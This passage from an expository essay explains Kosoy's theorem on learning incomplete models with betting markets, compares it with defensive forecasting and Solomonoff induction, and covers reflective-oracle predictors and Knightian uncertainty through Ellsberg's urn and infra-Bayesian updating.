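Kosoy therefore rescales the distance at every step. For the repeated bits, the distance between two sequences doubles with each observation, so after $n$ observations it is $2^{n+1-m}$, and the next bit always counts as much as the first bit did at the start. If $F_n$ is within 0.001 of $M_n$ on this scale, some member of $M_n$ agrees with it to within 0.0015 about the next bit, and to within 0.033 about any event that depends on the next six bits. For events that depend on the next eleven bits, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless. (The doubling is needed only because $F_n$ includes the past. A measure on future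 bits alone could use one fixed distance.)

### The theorem

Let $\mathcal H$ be any countable family of incomplete models, and write $d_n$ for the rescaled distance after $n$ observations. Kosoy proves that there is one forecaster such that, for every $M$ in $\mathcal H$ and every $\mu$ in $M$,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}d_n(F_n,M_n)=0\quad\text{with }\mu\text{-probability }1.$$

The forecasts almost certainly converge to every model in the family that contains the true measure. A countable family can include every model that a computer program could define.

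For the repeated bits, "almost certainly" means without exception, because every sequence that obeys the copying rule has probability 1 under some member of $M$. So on every such sequence, the forecast probability that the next copy will be correct tends to 1, and so does the probability for the tenth or hundredth copy from now.

A well-chosen family also makes up for the weak conditioning rule. Suppose that, for every pair of rational numbers $a<b$, the family includes the model in which the probability of a 1 always lies between $a$ and $b$. If the data come from a coin with probability 0.7 of a 1, the forecasts converge to the models with ranges 0.69 to 0.71, 0.699 to 0.701, and so on. The forecast probability of a 1 must then approach 0.7, although no single model in the family specifies this number.

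The theorem guarantees less about the distant future. Suppose $F_n$ gives each future copy an independent $1/n$ chance of being wrong. The probability of a mismatch among the next hundred copies tends to zero, so these forecasts converge to the copying rule. Yet every $F_n$ gives probability 1 to a mismatch at some point. For complete models, a Bayesian's forecasts eventually get even such remote events right, because they converge in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability over all events. *Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, which contains an earlier version of Kosoy's theorem, left open whether this stronger convergence is possible for incomplete models.

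Forecaster can extend the horizon by choosing different distances in advance. For example, the distance after $n$ observations could give full weight to every difference within the first $n^2$ bits. The theorem still holds, and the forecasts must get the copying rule right over a period that grows without limit. But the forecaster depends on this choice, so one forecaster need not work for every horizon.

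### Gamblers for each model

The proof begins with imaginary gamblers who bet against Forecaster. Each model in the family has one gambler for each tolerance $\epsilon=1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\ldots$, who bets only when $F_n$ is more than $\epsilon$ away from $M_n$. If this gambler buys a gamble $f$ at the forecast price, the gain on the sequence $x$ is

$$f(x)-E_{F_n}[f].$$

In the noisy-sensor model, a forecast of 0.04 for outcome 0 makes the choice of bet easy. A ticket on that outcome costs 0.04, but its expected payoff is at least 0.1 under every member of the model, so the gambler expects to gain at least 0.06 per ticket.

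The Hahn–Banach separation theorem provides a similar bet for every convex model. It gives a hyperplane with $F_n$ on one side and all of $M_n$ on the other. This hyperplane defines a gamble whose expected value under every member of $M_n$ is above its forecast price. If the distance from $F_n$ to $M_n$ is $r$, the gambler can find a gamble of size at most $r-\epsilon$ whose expected value under each member is at least $\tfrac12r(r-\epsilon)$ above that price.

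This step requires the model to be convex. If a model contained only two coins, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 of heads on a single toss, no bet against a forecast of 0.5 would be favourable under both.

The size of the bet falls smoothly to zero as $r$ approaches $\epsilon$. Kosoy uses further theorems to choose gambles that change continuously with the forecast and depend on the history in a well-behaved way.

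### Prices at which the gamblers cannot profit together

Forecaster now adds up all the bets and looks for a measure $P$ that prevents the gamblers from making a combined gain. Let $\beta(P,x)$ be what the combined gamble pays on the sequence $x$ if Forecaster announces $P$. Kosoy shows that some $P$ puts all its probability on sequences where $\beta(P,x)$ is as large as possible for that $P$. The price of the combined gamble under this $P$ is then its largest possible payoff, so the gamblers as a group cannot gain on any sequence.

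To find $P$, we assign to each measure $Q$ the set of all measures concentrated on the sequences where $\beta(Q,x)$ is largest. By the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem, some measure belongs to its own set, and we take this measure as $P$. In the yes-or-no game of Vovk and colleagues, this argument reduces to their three cases, in which Forecaster announces 1, announces 0 or finds a price at which Skeptic's stake is zero.

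Even if a group of gamblers makes no profit, one gambler could win without limit while the others lose without limit, so Kosoy limits the losses. Each gambler has copies with loss limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copy with limit $b$ has weight $1/b^3$, so one gambler's copies can lose at most $\sum 1/b^2=\pi^2/6$ together. The $k$th gambler on the list has weight $1/k^2$, which caps the group's losses at $\pi^4/36$, or about 2.7. The tenth gambler has weight 1/100, so the combined winnings of that gambler's copies cannot exceed about 271.

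The result holds on every sequence, with no assumption about probabilities. Any gambler whose losses stay bounded also has bounded winnings. Kosoy says that a forecaster who guarantees this dominates the gamblers.

Much of this construction comes from logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) studies a market in logical sentences, such as unproved statements of arithmetic, which a theorem prover gradually settles. It proves that a program can set the prices so that no efficient trading program can exploit them. The longer *Logical Induction* (2016) builds this program from three routines: one finds prices with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, one keeps traders within a budget, and one combines infinitely many traders into a single trader. Kosoy's proof has the same three parts, but the bets are on a sequence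 of possibly random observations instead of logical sentences.

Kosoy also acknowledges defensive forecasting, but describes it as a similar idea for a single probability of the next yes-or-no outcome. That is true of the 2005 paper, but in a 2007 note Vovk already lets Forecaster announce a measure on any compact space of outcomes, such as the space of infinite sequences, and credits the result to Levin. The remaining difference is when bets are settled. In Vovk's game, Reality reveals the complete outcome at the end of each round. Kosoy's gamblers bet repeatedly on one sequence that appears one observation at a time, so Forecaster has to set new prices while old bets are still open.

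### From limited profit to convergence

Suppose the true measure belongs to $M$, and consider $M$'s gambler with tolerance $\epsilon$. The expected gain from each bet is at least a fixed positive fraction $\alpha$ of the amount at risk. But a bet on observations far in the future may take a long time to settle, and a gambler who keeps adding bets could run up large debts in the meantime. Kosoy's gamblers therefore place a new bet only when the best and worst possible results of their existing bets differ by at most 1.

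In suitable units, once the gambler has risked a total of $k$, the expected gain is at least $\alpha k$. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that the actual gain falls short of this by more than $k^{3/4}$ is at most

$$e^{-\sqrt k/18}.$$

These probabilities have a finite sum over all $k$, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many such shortfalls. Since $\alpha k$ eventually outgrows $k^{3/4}$, a gambler who kept risking more without limit would have unbounded winnings and bounded losses. This cannot happen, because Forecaster dominates every gambler whose losses are bounded.

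The total amount the gambler ever risks must therefore be finite. Eventually the old bets are nearly settled and the gambler can bet in every round, yet the bets still shrink to zero. The expected gain on each bet is at least $\tfrac12r(r-\epsilon)$, so the distance $r$ cannot stay above $\epsilon$ by any fixed amount. This holds for every tolerance $\epsilon$, so $r$ tends to zero.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the waiting rule can make learning slow when the horizon is long. With the distances that give full weight to the first $n^2$ bits, a gambler who makes a large bet at step 10 may have to wait until step 100 for the result. The next bet may then stay open until step 10,000, and the one after that until step 100 million.

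### How this differs from Shafer and Vovk's game

Shafer and Vovk's Forecaster need only price the next outcome, whereas Kosoy's prices every future event at every step. Kosoy wanted this for long-term planning. In *towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, an informal sketch that preceded the theorem, Kosoy hoped that an agent could quickly learn a simple incomplete model of a complicated world and use it to make long-term plans. The theorem supports the hope that an agent can learn such a model, but not that it can do so quickly.

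To give a full forecast, Forecaster has to commit to numbers that no hypothesis supports. For the repeated bits, $F_n$ includes a probability for the next free bit, but nothing in the copying rule supports that probability. Vovk distinguishes predictions that are statements about reality, which a test can reject, from predictions that are only decisions. In Kosoy's theory, only the part of $F_n$ that a learned model constrains should be treated as a statement about reality, and a reader cannot identify that part from $F_n$ alone.

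The bettors also have different roles. Skeptic tests a hypothesis by betting at its prices, and gets rich if the hypothesis is wrong. Kosoy's gamblers bet at Forecaster's prices on behalf of a hypothesis, and would get rich if the hypothesis were right and Forecaster ignored it. So the theorem is about learning true models and doesn't provide a test that rejects false ones. A false model's gamblers may lose money up to their limits, but they don't have to.

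Defensive forecasting ensures that Skeptic's capital does not rise on any sequence. Kosoy's forecaster has a guarantee of this kind against the gamblers, but its convergence to a model is guaranteed only with probability 1 under a measure compatible with that model. For the noisy copying rule, every measure in the model gives probability zero to a sequence in which every copy is wrong. Such a sequence is still possible, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence to the model on it.

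Defensive forecasting also has practical algorithms such as K29, whereas Kosoy proves only that a suitable forecaster exists and does not address how to compute it. Kusum obtains explicit error bounds for a different predictor and a narrower class of models.

### Can a betting protocol express every incomplete model?

All three of Kosoy's examples can be written as protocols with bets on the next observation, because each model is closed under switching between its members. For the odd numbers, Skeptic can get a free ticket on "even". For the noisy sensor, Skeptic can sell a ticket on any outcome for 0.1, and profits if some outcome turns up too rarely.

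A protocol with bets on one bit at a time cannot fully express a model of coins with a fixed bias. Suppose the model consists of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3, a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7, and their mixtures. The protocol can only restrict the probability of 1 on each toss to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, so it allows a 1 followed by a 0 a probability of up to $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. Under the model this probability is exactly 0.21, since both coins give it that probability and so does every mixture of them.

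Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, warn against confusing a single random choice between these two coins with a fresh choice before every bit. The single choice gives a mixture that belongs to the model, while fresh choices give a fair coin, which belongs to it only once switching is allowed.

If the fixed bias can be any number from 0 to 1, bets on one bit at a time cannot test the model at all. Suppose a bet multiplies Skeptic's capital by $a$ after a 1 and by $b$ after a 0. For the bet to make no money on average under any bias $p$, we need

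$$pa+(1-p)b\le1\quad\text{for every }p\text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

Taking $p$ close to 1 gives $a\le1$, and taking $p$ close to 0 gives $b\le1$, so the capital can never rise. Ramdas and colleagues explain this geometrically by proving that if we close the set of fixed-bias coins under mixing and switching, and add limits, we get every probability measure on bit sequences.

Kosoy's gamblers can still bet on behalf of such models because they can bet on more than the next bit. If Forecaster announces a fair coin, a ticket on "1, then 0" costs 0.25. The gambler for the two-coin model sells this ticket and expects to gain 0.04 under every member of the model, although no bet on the next bit alone is favourable under both coins. If a model allows any bias, "1, then 0" and "0, then 1" must still be equally likely, so a gambler can expect to profit whenever Forecaster prices them differently.

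A betting game can therefore express these models if it offers bets on several observations at once. Frongillo's general definition of a game allows this, because the outcome can be the whole sequence and the bets can be any set of gambles on it. For a fixed number of bits, we can offer every gamble whose expectation is zero or negative under every member of a closed model $M$. The measures compatible with those bets are then exactly the members of $M$. Skeptic no longer has a simple running total after every bit, because a bet on several bits stays open until the last of them appears.

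Ramdas and colleagues instead keep a running record with an e-process. As with the 0.4 and 0.6 coins earlier, the record is the smallest capital held by any bettor, but now there is one bettor against each possible bias. All the bettors base their bets on the same average over Markov chains, in which the probability of each bit depends on the one before it. If the bits alternate between 0 and 1, the record reaches about 17,000 after 20 bits, which is very strong evidence against every fixed bias.

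## Whether one Bayesian predictor can learn partial rules

Kosoy's forecaster depends on a market of gamblers and a fixed-point theorem. Neither would be necessary if an ordinary Bayesian mixture with enough hypotheses learned partial rules. The obvious candidate is the predictor Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which mixes all hypotheses that computer programs can express.

### Solomonoff's predictor

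Imagine a computer that tosses a fair coin to get each bit of its program. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. A particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print $x$, counting only the part that the computer needs to read to do so. Strings with short programs therefore get high probabilities. The forecast for the next bit $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

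Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that $M$ is also a Bayesian mixture, in which each hypothesis $\nu_i$ has a weight $w_i$. A sum is at least as large as any of its terms, so

$$M(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

This property is called dominance. If a predictor's loss on each bit is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, then on any data $M$'s total loss exceeds that of $\nu_i$ by at most $\log_2(1/w_i)$. For a hypothesis with weight $2^{-100}$, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg argues that dominance is what makes the predictor reliable, and doubts that its preference for short programs adds anything.

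No program can compute these forecasts, because $M$ learns every computable sequence and no computable forecaster does. A program can play Dawid's Reality against any computable forecaster by always choosing a bit to which the forecaster gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the forecaster never learns it.

$M$ is also not quite a probability measure. Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing another bit, so $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. The difference is the probability that the sequence ends at $x$. Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure.

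### Why one good hypothesis is not enough

One of the hypotheses in $M$ copies perfectly and treats the free bits as fair coin tosses. It might seem that $M$ must therefore learn to copy. A mixture of just two hypotheses shows why this does not follow. Hypothesis A is the one just described. Hypothesis B happens to know every free bit in advance, but treats the copies as coin tosses. With equal weights at the start, and on a sequence that obeys the copying rule, they give these probabilities to the bits that occur:

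| Predictor | Free bit | Copy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal mixture | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

After each free bit, B has twice the weight of A, because it gave that bit twice the probability. The copy then makes the weights equal again. So the mixture always gives the correct copy a probability of 2/3.

Adding a third hypothesis, which takes its free bits from B and its copies from A, solves the problem. It gives each pair probability 1, so its weight doubles relative to the others with every pair. If programs can compute A and B, a program can also compute this combination, so Solomonoff's mixture includes it. The danger is a predictor of the free bits that the mixture cannot combine with the copying rule, such as $M$ itself. $M$ may do well on some of the free bits, but its hypotheses do not include "follow $M$ on the free bits and copy the rest",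 because no program can compute $M$'s forecasts.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave a more general reason for distrusting Bayesian mixtures. Because every hypothesis in a usable prior has limited complexity, Kosoy said, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". If the free bits are too complex for any of the hypotheses, the standard theorems offer no guarantee.

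Ryabko (2016) proves in *Things Bayes can't do* that the worry is sometimes justified. For certain uncountable sets of predictors, some forecaster does as well in the long run as the best member of the set on any data, but every Bayesian mixture of the members falls behind by an amount proportional to the length of the sequence. Neither argument settles the case of the repeated bits, though. A particular mixture may still succeed on a particular rule without a general guarantee.

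### The ordinary predictor on the repeated bits

Lattimore and colleagues used $M$'s missing probability to prove that it fails in a limited sense. For a chosen number $n$, their construction starts with the empty string and runs a program that computes better and better lower bounds on $M$. Whenever the bounds show that adding some bit would give a string with $M$ above $2^{-n}$, the construction adds the opposite bit. Each addition rules out more than $2^{-n}$ of the probability, which totals at most 1, so the process stops after fewer than $2^n$ bits.

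The final string, $z$, has two continuations, and $M$ assigns each at most $2^{-n}$. But a short program that contains the number $n$ can print $z$, so $M(z)$ is much larger, at least about $1/n^2$. For $n=30$, ignoring constant factors, the two continuations together get less than two millionths of the probability of $z$. The rest goes to the possibility that nothing follows $z$.

Lattimore and colleagues join strings like this, with larger and larger $n$, into one endless sequence and then write every bit twice. The result obeys the copying rule. But infinitely often, just before a copy is due, $M$ assigns at least some fixed positive share of its probability to the sequence ending there, so its forecast for the correct copy does not converge to 1.

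This failure is strange because the probability $M$ gives to the correct copy stays above some positive number, while the probability it gives to the wrong bit becomes negligible by comparison. Anyone who always bets on the likelier bit will, from some point on, be right about every copy.

The remedy is to rescale the two probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did. Lattimore and colleagues prove that this normalised version learns every computable partial rule. Suppose a program takes each history as input and either predicts the next bit or abstains, and is never wrong on the actual sequence. If it makes infinitely many predictions, the normalised probability of the correct bit at those steps tends to 1.

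The proof turns mistakes into halting programs. With the rule in hand, we can watch any program's output and stop it at its first mismatch, which leaves a program that prints one finite string and halts. Let $m(x)$ be the total probability of the programs that print exactly $x$ and halt. Three facts then rule out a persistent error:

- Up to a constant factor, $M$ of a history followed by the wrong bit is no larger than $m$ of the same string.
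- Changing the last bit of a string changes $m$ by at most a constant factor.
- Along every infinite sequence, $m$ becomes negligible compared with $M$.

So the wrong bit's probability becomes negligible compared with the right bit's, whatever the free bits are. Kosoy's "dogmatic belief" does no harm in this case, at least in the long run.

The proof gives no rate of convergence, though Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since determined rates for computable patterns. The proof also depends on stopping at the first mismatch, so it does not cover noisy rules, which a mismatch does not contradict. The forum post *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* gives the simplest form of the difficulty, which is whether the forecasts for the odd bits converge to one half when a fair coin sets those bits and an adversary sets the even ones.

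### Reflective oracles

The two-hypothesis example suggests another remedy, which is to give the predictor a class of hypotheses that may use the predictor's own forecasts. Reflective oracles make this possible, although researchers developed them for a different problem. jessicata (2015) explains in *Forum Digest* that Solomonoff induction can predict a computable environment but runs into trouble when the environment contains the predictor itself.

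A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly whenever the probability differs from $p$, but may answer at random when the probability is exactly $p$.

Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again. The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, which makes the probability exactly one half.

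A program can locate a probability by binary search, querying the oracle about one threshold after another. If a program sometimes runs for ever, the oracle's answers implicitly divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a proper probability measure, with no probability left over for the sequence ending.

Kusum, working with Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar, uses a predictor $\xi$ that belongs to this class of measures and dominates every member. Each measure's weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of its shortest description. Because $\xi$ is in the class, any measure that a program can compute from $\xi$'s forecasts is too.

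### Moving the forecast into the interval

We can now build the hypothesis that $M$ lacked. Suppose a partial rule gives computable bounds $l(\sigma)$ and $u(\sigma)$ on the probability of a 1 after each history $\sigma$. Let $\nu$ copy $\xi$'s forecast if it lies between the bounds, and otherwise move it to the nearer bound:

$$\nu(1\mid\sigma)=\max\{l(\sigma),\,\min\{\xi(1\mid\sigma),\,u(\sigma)\}\}.$$

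For the repeated bits, $\nu$ agrees with $\xi$ on every free bit and is certain of every copy. Since $\xi$ dominates $\nu$, on any sequence and after any number of rounds,

$$\frac{\nu(x_1\ldots x_n)}{\xi(x_1\ldots x_n)}\le 2^{K+C}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the bounds, and the constant $C$ depends only on the predictor and programming language. The ratio on the left is the capital of a Skeptic who starts with 1 and bets at $\xi$'s prices as if $\nu$ were right. Dominance therefore puts a fixed limit on this Skeptic's winnings.

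The two forecasts agree on the free bits, so Skeptic does not bet on them. A correct copy to which $\xi$ gave probability $p$ multiplies Skeptic's capital by $1/p$. If $K+C$ is 100 bits, $\xi$ can give the correct copy a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each such copy at least doubles the capital, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times. Both limits hold however an opponent chooses the free bits. The mixture of A and B always forecasts 2/3, so it would exceed the 100-bit limit after 171 copies.

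For intervals of positive width, a single sequence no longer determines who was right, so Kusum's theorem is about averages. Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi$'s forecast in round $t$ to the permitted interval, counted as 0 if the forecast is inside it. If the true measure $\mu$ respects the bounds, then

$$2\,E_\mu\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\Bigr]\le (K+C)\ln 2.$$

To prove this, Kusum shows that whenever $\xi$ is a distance $d$ outside the interval, the logarithm of Skeptic's capital grows by at least $2d^2$ on average. Suppose the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and $\xi$ announces 0.2, so that $\nu$ announces 0.4. The least favourable true probability for Skeptic is 0.4, and the expected growth is then

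$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}\approx0.105,$$

which is more than $2\times0.2^2=0.08$. The logarithm of the capital can never exceed $(K+C)\ln2$, so the expected total of these gains cannot either.

With $K+C=100$, the right side of the bound is about 69.3. Every forecast more than 0.1 outside the interval adds at least 0.02 to the left side, so the expected number of such forecasts over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 3,500. For a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 350,000. The theorem does not determine when these forecasts occur, and Kusum gives no value for $C$, so 100 bits is only an illustration.

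The sum is finite with probability 1, so the distances tend to zero. If both bounds coincide, $\xi$ therefore learns a noisy rule exactly. When each copy is correct with probability 0.9, the forecasts of $\xi$ for the copies approach 0.9 and 0.1. In the coin-and-adversary example, its forecasts for the coin approach one half.

A single Bayesian predictor can therefore learn computable interval rules, as long as its hypotheses may refer to its own forecasts. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of model but has no comparable bound. Kusum narrows this difference in scope by extending the interval result to events that depend on the next $m$ bits, for any fixed $m$, with a bound roughly $m$ times as large. This covers some constraints that intervals for single bits cannot express. For example, if a coin has a fixed bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, "1, then 0" always has probability 0.21, so $\xi$'s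 probability for that event must converge to 0.21.

### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum also proves a result that needs no assumption about the true measure. Let $w$ be any computable function that gives each possible forecast a weight between 0 and 1, such as a bump centred on 0.7. On every sequence where the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average of $\xi$'s errors tends to zero.

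The proof reuses the betting strategy from the law of large numbers. For a small number $y$, the comparison hypothesis changes $\xi$'s probabilities so that Skeptic's capital is multiplied by

$$1+y\,w(p_t)(x_t-p_t)$$

in each round, where $p_t$ is $\xi$'s probability of a 1. Its capital cannot exceed $2^{K+C}$, where $K$ is now the length of the program for this hypothesis, and the earlier algebra limits the average error. If $K+C$ is again 100 bits and $y=0.1$, then after 10,000 forecasts at full weight the average error is at most about $0.069+0.1\approx0.17$.

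In defensive forecasting, Forecaster prepares for particular tests and stops Skeptic's capital from rising at all. Against $\xi$, each computable strategy can win some capital, up to a limit that depends on the length of its program, but $\xi$ passes all the tests in this class without anyone choosing them beforehand, which no program could do. K29, a defensive forecasting algorithm, must be given its tests, but it needs only a binary search and its guarantee has known constants.

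Both methods rely on continuous tests, since any computable function of the forecast is continuous. Against Dawid's Reality, $\xi$'s forecasts must therefore converge to one half, as defensive forecasts do. If Reality is instead a program that has to query the oracle about whether $\xi$'s forecast is above one half, that program is one of the hypotheses that $\xi$ dominates. Any forecast other than exactly one half differs from the program's own probability by more than one half, and with probability 1 this happens only finitely often. From some point on, $\xi$'s forecast is exactly one half, and the oracle's coin tosses determine the bits.

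### The price of the oracle

No program can act as a reflective oracle. The best available substitute comes from *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025), which proves that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means a program can make a series of guesses about such an oracle that eventually settle on the right values, but the program doesn't indicate when they have settled.

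Sterkenburg's objection to all limit-computable predictors also applies to $\xi$. Someone who has to issue a forecast must decide when to stop waiting and use the current guess. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable forecaster, which never learns some computable sequences. $\xi$ is therefore a standard for judging practical methods, and its guarantee does not extend to finite approximations of it.

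Sterkenburg also asks why anyone willing to give up computability would not mix all the computable measures, which avoids semimeasures. Partial rules give one reason not to. That mixture is not computable, so it lies outside its own class of hypotheses. The version of it that moves each forecast into the permitted interval can also lie outside the class. When it does, Kusum's argument has no hypothesis in the class to compare the mixture with.

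The same obstacle leaves the question about noisy rules open for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, even after normalisation. Kusum's method would need a hypothesis that agrees with the predictor on the free bits and gives each copy a 0.9 chance of being correct. Without the oracle, the predictor's class contains no such hypothesis.

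## Knightian uncertainty and acting on a partial forecast

Even a perfectly learned partial rule may not determine the best decision, because the payoff may depend on something the rule leaves open, such as a free bit. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why firms make profits and losses when, in theory, perfect competition brings the price of every good to its cost. Ordinary risk cannot explain this, because a manufacturer who knows that one bottle in a hundred will break can treat the breakages as a cost like any other. Knight called measurable chances of this sort "risk" and said they are "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used "uncertainty" only for what nobody can measure, and argued that profit comes from it.

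Frank Ramsey and L. J. Savage later seemed to remove the distinction. They inferred a person's probabilities from the bets she prefers, so it no longer mattered whether she had any statistics. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if she had a probability for every event. One axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two gambles pay the same amount when some event happens, changing that shared amount should not change which gamble the person prefers.

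### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) tested this principle with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball at random. Would you rather have a ticket that pays \$100 if the ball is red, or one that pays if it is black? Would you rather have a ticket that pays \$100 if the ball is either red or yellow, or one that pays if it is either black or yellow?

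Very often, people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both choices. If the chances of the three colours are $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$, the choices require

$$p_R>p_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_B+p_Y>p_R+p_Y .$$

Subtracting $p_Y$ from both sides of the second inequality gives $p_B>p_R$, which contradicts the first. The person's attitude to money doesn't matter, because every ticket pays either \$100 or nothing.

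Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, but it included people who knew the axioms well. Several of them reconsidered their choices and kept them, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked. Knight had expected the opposite. He wrote that a person who did not know the proportions in an urn would have to bet as if the chances were equal. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white in unknown proportion, and found that aversion to this ambiguity was only a secondary phenomenon. These results are therefore better evidence that thoughtful people can prefer known odds than that most people do.

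### Two rules for choosing

The chance of red is $\tfrac13$. Let $q$ be the chance of black, which can be anything from 0 to $\tfrac23$, leaving $\tfrac23-q$ for yellow. The four tickets then have these expected payoffs:

| Ticket pays \$100 on | Expected payoff | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | \$33.33 | \$33.33 | \$33.33 |
| black | $100q$ | \$0 | \$66.67 |
| red or yellow | $100(1-q)$ | \$33.33 | \$100 |
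| black or yellow | \$66.67 | \$66.67 | \$66.67 |

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived a rule for such cases from a weaker set of axioms than Savage's. Given a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions and a utility $u(a)$ for each option $a$, the person chooses the option that achieves

$$\max_a\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ E_P[u(a)].$$

Applying this rule to the urn means comparing each ticket's lowest expected payoff. This is \$33.33 for red and \$0 for black, and \$66.67 for "black or yellow" and \$33.33 for "red or yellow", so the rule yields the common choices of red and "black or yellow". The minimum must be taken over distributions rather than outcomes. As Ellsberg points out, someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent, because every ticket can end up paying nothing.

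Truman Bewley proposed a different rule in 1986. A person leaves the status quo $s$ for an alternative $a$ only if

$$E_P[u(a)]>E_P[u(s)]\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P.$$

This rule permits Ellsberg's choices but does not predict them. Black is better than red if $q$ is above $\tfrac13$ and worse if it is below, so someone who already holds either ticket keeps it, and the same is true of the other pair.

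If the person starts with only cash, and utility is proportional to money, then under either rule she buys a ticket only if it costs less than its lowest expected payoff, which is Walley's buying price. The rules differ once she owns something. Suppose she holds a ticket on black and can buy one on yellow. Together they have an expected payoff of \$66.67 whatever $q$ is, so under the worst-case rule she can pay nearly that much for the yellow ticket, even though she would pay nothing for it on its own. Under Bewley's rule she still pays nothing, because the black ticket adds the same amount to her expected payoff whether or not she buys the yellow one.

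She can avoid a price of zero for the black ticket, which seems extreme, by considering only some of the possible proportions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies the worst-case rule to another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Suppose she considers probabilities of red from $\tfrac12-t$ to $\tfrac12+t$, where she has to choose $t$ herself because the rule does not determine it. A \$100 ticket on either colour is then worth $100(\tfrac12-t)$ dollars to her. With $t=0.1$ she values each ticket at \$40, although the two together are certain to pay \$100.

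### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can put a probability on the unknown proportion too. If nothing favours black over yellow, each colour has a chance of one third, and the person should be indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices. The Bayesian can also account for any suspicion that the experimenter has rigged the urn. Ellsberg accepts that people can form such an overall estimate, but says they can still ask how far to rely on it, and may act differently depending on the answer.

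If the person may choose which colour to bet on, she can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide between black and yellow. Her chance of winning is then exactly one in three, whatever the mix of the two colours in the urn. Ellsberg notes that Howard Raiffa's experiments with students sometimes allowed this.

The strongest version of the Bayesian reply is that the worst-case rule can lead to a sure loss. Suppose she holds the ticket on "red or yellow".

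1. She pays \$20 to exchange it for "black or yellow". Her lowest expected payoff rises from \$33.33 to \$46.67 after the fee.
2. A referee looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, she collects \$100, but her original ticket would have paid that too, so she has wasted \$20.
3. If the ball is not yellow, her ticket now pays only on black and the original pays only on red. She conditions every distribution on the news. The chance of black is then between 0 and $\tfrac23$, and the chance of red is between $\tfrac13$ and 1. She therefore pays another \$20 to get the original ticket back.

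She ends up at least \$20 worse off than if she had never traded. A Bayesian would not make this series of trades, and neither would someone following Bewley's rule, who trades only when every distribution favours it.

She can avoid the loss by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first. Infra-Bayesianism, the decision theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel built on incomplete models, instead changes how she updates. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an observation rules out some outcomes, this method adds what they would have contributed to the expected payoff as a separate term. In the urn, that term is $100(\tfrac23-q)$, the contribution from yellow. Adding it to each ticket's payoff on the remaining colours gives $100(1-q)$ for "red or yellow" and \$66.67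 for "black or yellow", the same as before the announcement, so she keeps her ticket.

Her plans are now consistent, but a Bayesian can still object that her choice between red and black depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though she knows the ball is not yellow.

### What the set stands for

The force of this dispute depends on what the set of distributions means, and the same set can mean quite different things.

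A set of values of $q$ can represent a person's ignorance. The urn has a definite composition that she could discover. If she draws 900 balls, putting each one back, and 500 of them are black, she has good reason to drop values of $q$ near 0. Here the worst-case rule expresses an attitude to ignorance that a Bayesian may reasonably reject.

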